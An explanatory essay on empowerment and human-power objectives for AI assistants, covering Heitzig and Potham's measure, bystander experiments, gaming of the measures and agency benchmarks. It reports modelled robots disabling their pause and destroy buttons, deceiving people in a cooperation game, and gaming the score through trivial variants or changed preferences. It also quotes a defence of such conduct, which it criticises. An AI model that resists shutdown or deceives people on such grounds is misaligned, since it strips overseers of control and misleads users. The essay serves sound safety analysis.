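In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment, which comes from information theory. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a random outcome S in bits:

H(S) = −(the sum of p(s) × log₂ p(s) over every possible outcome s).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a person's action A and the outcome S is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty:

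I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Empowerment is the highest mutual information that the person could produce by any way of choosing, including choosing at random:

E = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions for A.

Engineers call this quantity channel capacity, the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Here the person's actions are the message sent, and the later state of the world is the message received. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) restates the original definition, in which A is a fixed-length sequence of actions and S is the state at its end.

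Empowerment takes a simple form if every action has a certain result. Knowing the action then removes all the uncertainty, so H(S | A) = 0 and the mutual information is just H(S). With k reachable outcomes, H(S) is at most log₂ k, and it reaches this value when all k are equally likely. The person can make them equally likely by picking one action for each outcome and choosing among these at random. So

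E = log₂ k,

as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) also notes. Since log₂ k rises with k, empowerment in a world without chance ranks menus exactly as the counting rule does. Every one-option menu has 0 bits, and {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} have 1 bit each. As with counting, the result depends on how finely we describe the options: if we ignore colour, the menu with two cars falls to 0 bits.

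Empowerment is lower when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a ticket machine offers the train and the red car but issues the wrong ticket one time in ten. The traveller's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. If the machine always issues the wrong ticket, empowerment is 1 bit again, because a traveller who knew about the fault could still get either vehicle, even though one who doesn't know about it never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a related measure, the information an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens. Rewiring an interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome doesn't change that measure.

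High empowerment can still be useful to someone whose goals are unknown. Ji and colleagues prove that in a world with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a minimum on how much an agent there can gain by adapting to a reward it learns later. The theorem assumes that the possible rewards favour no direction over any other. Without this assumption, an empowered state may allow no useful adaptation. Counting options had the same limitation, since it measured flexibility correctly only for someone equally likely to have any preference ordering.

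### Earlier attempts to protect options

Researchers first tried to keep options open as a way to limit AI systems' side effects. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that penalises an AI system for making states of the world harder to reach, and another that protects the system's ability to pursue a range of auxiliary objectives. Neither method measures what people themselves can do. Researchers later built assistants that maximise a person's empowerment, or just the number of choices open to them, without inferring what the person is trying to achieve.

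### Counting the goals that a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025) developed a measure of whether people can get what they might want, which empowerment does not measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the measure a fuller axiomatic basis. Sen's capability approach helped inspire their work. They call the AI system a robot and define a possible goal g as the set of states of the world in which the goal counts as attained. The robot has a model of how a person would act given each possible goal, but no beliefs about which goal the person actually has.

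In the 2026 version, the capability of person h to attain goal g from state s is

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s;
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state in which the goal does not hold;
- C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g) otherwise, where s′ is the next state.

The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so C is the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

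I(s) = log₂ of the sum of C(s, g)^ζ over all possible goals g.

Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is above 1, which rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the formula for I from seven axioms. Under the first four, roughly, power depends only on the capabilities and not on which goals they belong to, it rises with every capability, a goal equally attainable in two situations does not affect how their power compares, and adding an unattainable goal does not change power. Together these imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal. Under the fifth, shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable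 one increases power. The sixth requires rankings to stay the same if all capabilities shrink by the same factor, which forces each term to be C raised to an exponent. The seventh makes power add up across unrelated activities, which gives the logarithm.

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem has the same structure. Treating all goals alike corresponds to their no-choice axiom, and ignoring equally attainable goals corresponds to their independence axiom. But the new theorem counts goals rather than options, and one option can serve several goals.

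This leads to an inference that neither paper draws. If the result of each action is certain, the person makes no mistakes and we ignore delay, then a goal is attainable exactly when at least one option on the menu achieves it. The sum inside the logarithm is then a diversity function in which every goal is an attribute of weight 1. The measure's result for the train and the cars therefore depends on which goals are listed.

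| Possible goals | {blue car, red car} | {train, red car} |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle separately | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Going by rail; going by road | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each vehicle separately; going by road | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

The 2025 paper suggests dividing all possible courses of events into goals that do not overlap, as in the first two rows. The measure then counts groups of similar options.

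### How the robot models people

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version specifies the model of human behaviour in more detail. Let U(s′, g) be 1 if goal g holds in the next state and 0 otherwise. The person values an action a at

Q(s, g, a) is the average, over the actions the person expects others to take, of the lowest expected value of U(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) across the actions still open to the robot.

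With probability ν the person follows habit, and otherwise they choose action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. V is the average of Q over these choices. The person assumes the worst about the robot, so the robot can increase the person's power by ruling out some of its actions. The robot measures what the person can actually attain by repeating the calculation with its own planned behaviour instead of the worst case, and its own beliefs about other people instead of the person's.

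In this model, more options can mean less power. Suppose someone with two options picks the one they want 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to β = 2. If each of k options achieves a different goal, they pick correctly with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), and their power is highest at about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With ζ = 2, the best menu size is six, which gives 1.09 bits. A menu of 20 gives only 0.65 bits, although its empowerment is 4.3 bits.

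### Combining people, time and risk

The robot has to combine everyone's power into one number. In the following table, h ranges over people, t over future times and s′ over possible next states.

| Quantity | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| One person's power | W = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ | I = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ |
| Everyone's power now | U = −(Σ_h 2^(−ξW))^η | P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξI) |
| Long-term power | V = U + γ × expected V(s′) | L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ_t γ^t 2^(−ηP))^ρ |
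| Probability of an action | Proportional to (−γ × expected V(s′))^(−β) | Proportional to (expected 2^(−L(s′)))^(−β) |

In the first row, V is the person's chance of attaining a goal. In the lower rows, U and V are part of the robot's own objective, γ is the robot's discount factor, and β is how strictly it maximises. If ρ = 1, the lower three rows of the two versions give the same behaviour for the same individual powers, because V = −2^(−L).

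Under the axioms for P, people count equally, moving power from the more powerful to the less powerful is an improvement, and adding a person with unlimited power does not change the total. The parameter ξ controls how strongly the measure protects those with least power. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. More generally, the 2026 paper proves that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for that loss.

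The protection is weaker in larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, the terms in the sum total 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1. But if each of the other two then has more than four certain options, the total falls below 1.5 and the robot's score improves. So the robot could leave one person with no choice in order to give the other two a few more options. A higher ξ prevents this in a group of three, but no fixed value prevents it in groups of every size.

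The axioms allow several formulas for handling time and risk. Heitzig and Potham choose ones that score power higher when it is steady over time and certain. The robot also maximises softly, meaning that it usually takes the actions with the highest scores but sometimes takes others. They intend this as a safeguard in case the measure misses something important about power.

### What the robot would do

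The only experiment in the two papers, reported in 2025, used a small grid with one robot, one simulated person and a locked door between the person and the cell they were trying to reach. The robot did not know which cell that was, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions without knowing what someone wants. But a robot that counted the cells within the person's reach would have had the same reason to open the door, so the experiment doesn't test what is new about the measure.

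The other predictions come from calculations on simple models. A robot following this objective would tell people what its buttons do and commit itself to responding that way, since people can get what they want more reliably if they know how the robot will respond. It would usually divide resources equally. It would tend to follow social norms, because people plan assuming that others will follow them.

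The robot would also ask people to confirm their orders. If people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time and have a discount factor of 0.99, it would ask for confirmation twice according to the 2025 paper and once according to the 2026 paper. The predictions differ because the 2025 calculation discounts only the rounds that fail, while the 2026 calculation also discounts the time taken by the round that succeeds.

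Some predictions of Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model are less welcome, because the robot sometimes disables the buttons used to stop it. Suppose a person could attain 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1 per cent chance at each step of pressing either a pause button or a button that destroys the robot. The robot will normally enable the pause button but disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently reduce the person's power. If the person could attain only about one goal without help, the robot disables the pause button too. Such a robot may therefore be harder to switch off when people depend on it more.

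The robot might also deceive people. In one example, two people can each cooperate or defect, and each would rather defect if the other cooperates. The robot gets its best score by making each falsely believe that the other will defect, since both then cooperate. In another example, the robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has 100 attainable goals, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that they'll take it is below about one in a million. Few people would object in this case, but the same reasoning could lead the robot to withhold many risky options that people value having.

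### Empowering one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant works for somebody else. They generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. In one set of training runs, the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in another it inferred the user's goal and helped with that. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence on what happened over the next three steps than they would have had with an assistant that moved at random.

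| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when assistant maximised user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant did not move it. The random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the measure counts failing to help as disempowerment.

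The results give some support to empowerment as an objective, because the two most capable kinds of assistant did much less harm when they maximised empowerment than when they pursued an inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop them getting in the user's way. An empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this, because it calculated empowerment as if the bystander moved at random. If this explanation is right, the advantage might disappear with a different method of computing empowerment.

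The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment and looked at 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Maximising the sum can also increase inequality. Taking one person from 1 bit to 0 and the other from 1 bit to 3 raises the sum from 2 to 3, whereas Heitzig and Potham's P falls if ξ = 1.

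### Raising the score without helping anyone

A measure that works well for judging menus may work badly as an objective, because a capable optimizer will search for any way to raise the score. Except for results credited to particular papers, the cases below are inferences from the formulas, not experimental findings.

Adding trivial variants can raise empowerment. If a system removes the train and offers cars in 1,000 shades, the traveller's empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 10. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that maximises empowerment can choose an interface with broad influence over things nobody cares about instead of one that lets people attain every goal they might have. In their simulations of random environments, measures of empowerment, goal attainment and the information revealed about a person's goal were correlated, but they ranked the same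 state highest only about half the time.

Counting goals does not solve the problem if each shade is a separate goal. Because the person's ability to choose is limited, the robot will offer only so many shades, but it may still choose them over real variety. In the earlier example with β = 2 and ζ = 2, the train and a car give 0.63 bits, while six shades of car give 1.09. Grouping the shades removes this incentive, but the system could then look for variants just different enough to count as separate groups.

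Empowerment is hard to compute, so some researchers use substitutes. According to Heitzig and Potham, one group used the variance of the final states that a person would reach by acting at random. On van Hees's scale of political opinions, a random choice among all the opinions from 0 to 10 has a variance of 10. A random choice between only 0 and 10 has a variance of 25, so a system that maximised the variance would ban every opinion between them. The greatest-distance rule neither rewards nor penalises such a ban.

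A diversity function gives no weight to attributes missing from its list. If the list for jobs includes pay, hours and security but not safety, a system could replace safe jobs with dangerous ones that offer a slightly wider range of pay. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one goal, but this doesn't ensure that the goals distinguish good states from bad ones. If the only goal that involves driving is "going by road", a safe road and a deadly one count the same, as long as any crash comes after the goal has been attained and the robot gives little weight to later power.

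If a measure uses people's own preferences, a system may be able to raise its score more easily by persuading people than by helping them. It could close the medical schools and then teach Bob to prefer farming. This is the problem of adaptive preferences, except that here the system causes the adaptation deliberately. A measure based on expected future preferences has the same weakness if the system can influence those preferences. Heitzig and Potham's measure is less vulnerable, because it counts becoming a doctor as a possible goal whatever Bob now wants. But it depends on people's beliefs and habits, so the system still has a reason to change those, as the example of cooperation and defection shows.

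### The proponents' replies

Heitzig and Potham discuss several of these problems. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, they acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal instead, so that nobody has to draw up a list. This prevents people from manipulating the list, but it worsens the problem of trivial variants, because two states that differ only in the shade of a car become two goals.

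They also rely on soft maximisation, which makes extreme behaviour less certain, but perhaps not by much. With β = 5, the value in the 2025 experiment, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. If a trick raises the score by several bits, the robot will almost always use it.

To discourage deception, they suggest penalizing the robot when what people believe about each other differs from how it expects them to behave. To discourage the robot from making people dependent on it, designers could have it assume that it might break down or turn against people at any time. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it. These changes address failures that the designers have already thought of, and a more capable system may find others.

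Heitzig and Potham also reply that a robot would manipulate people or refuse to be switched off only when doing so increases total human power, so it is unclear whether such behavior is undesirable. This is the weakest reply because it assumes that the measure is correct, and these cases are evidence that it may not be. Elsewhere they are more cautious, calling for independent attempts to break the whole approach and warning that a robot might learn a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world in which people seem more powerful than they are.

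A more promising suggestion is to use the measure as a constraint. The robot would help someone with an ordinary task but reject actions expected to reduce total human power in the long run. It would gain nothing by raising the score above the required level. It could still use a trivial gain to offset a real loss in the score, but it would have a reason to do so only when the constraint would otherwise rule out an action useful for the task.

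### How AI assistants affect people's agency now

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they associate with human agency, meaning people's capacity to shape their own future. For each behaviour, they used one language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users and another to score the tested models' replies.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
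|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of conventional benefits such as money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph that contains one false statement | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39% |
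| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the model | 33% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. The scores depend on debatable judgements about what supports agency, and human raters often disagreed. The scoring model's ratings matched the average human rating better than individual raters' did. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025. Each test covers only a single reply.

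The benchmark measures how an assistant behaves, not how many options a person has. A user who asks whether to quit their job can quit or stay whatever the model replies, so every measure of menu size gives the same result before and after the reply. The reply can, however, affect who makes the decision. This resembles the difference between Jill choosing for herself and her friend choosing for her, which Kreps's formula could not represent.

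Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that those people have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. The researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could have these effects.

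The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe problems of all three kinds were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of these, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and some later regretted sending them. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also became more common in conversations that users had rated. The researchers could not determine why, but the kinds of users giving feedback may have changed.

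Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, being disempowered is different from lacking options. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered, despite having very few options. Someone who lets an AI system write a public comment that misrepresents their views counts as disempowered, even though they could have written their own. An AI system could therefore give people a huge number of options and still disempower them.

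Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than conversations in general. Developers who train assistants on such ratings may therefore unintentionally encourage the behaviour. The ratings might also reflect a lasting wish to leave some decisions to others, in which case it is less clear that the users have lost anything they value.
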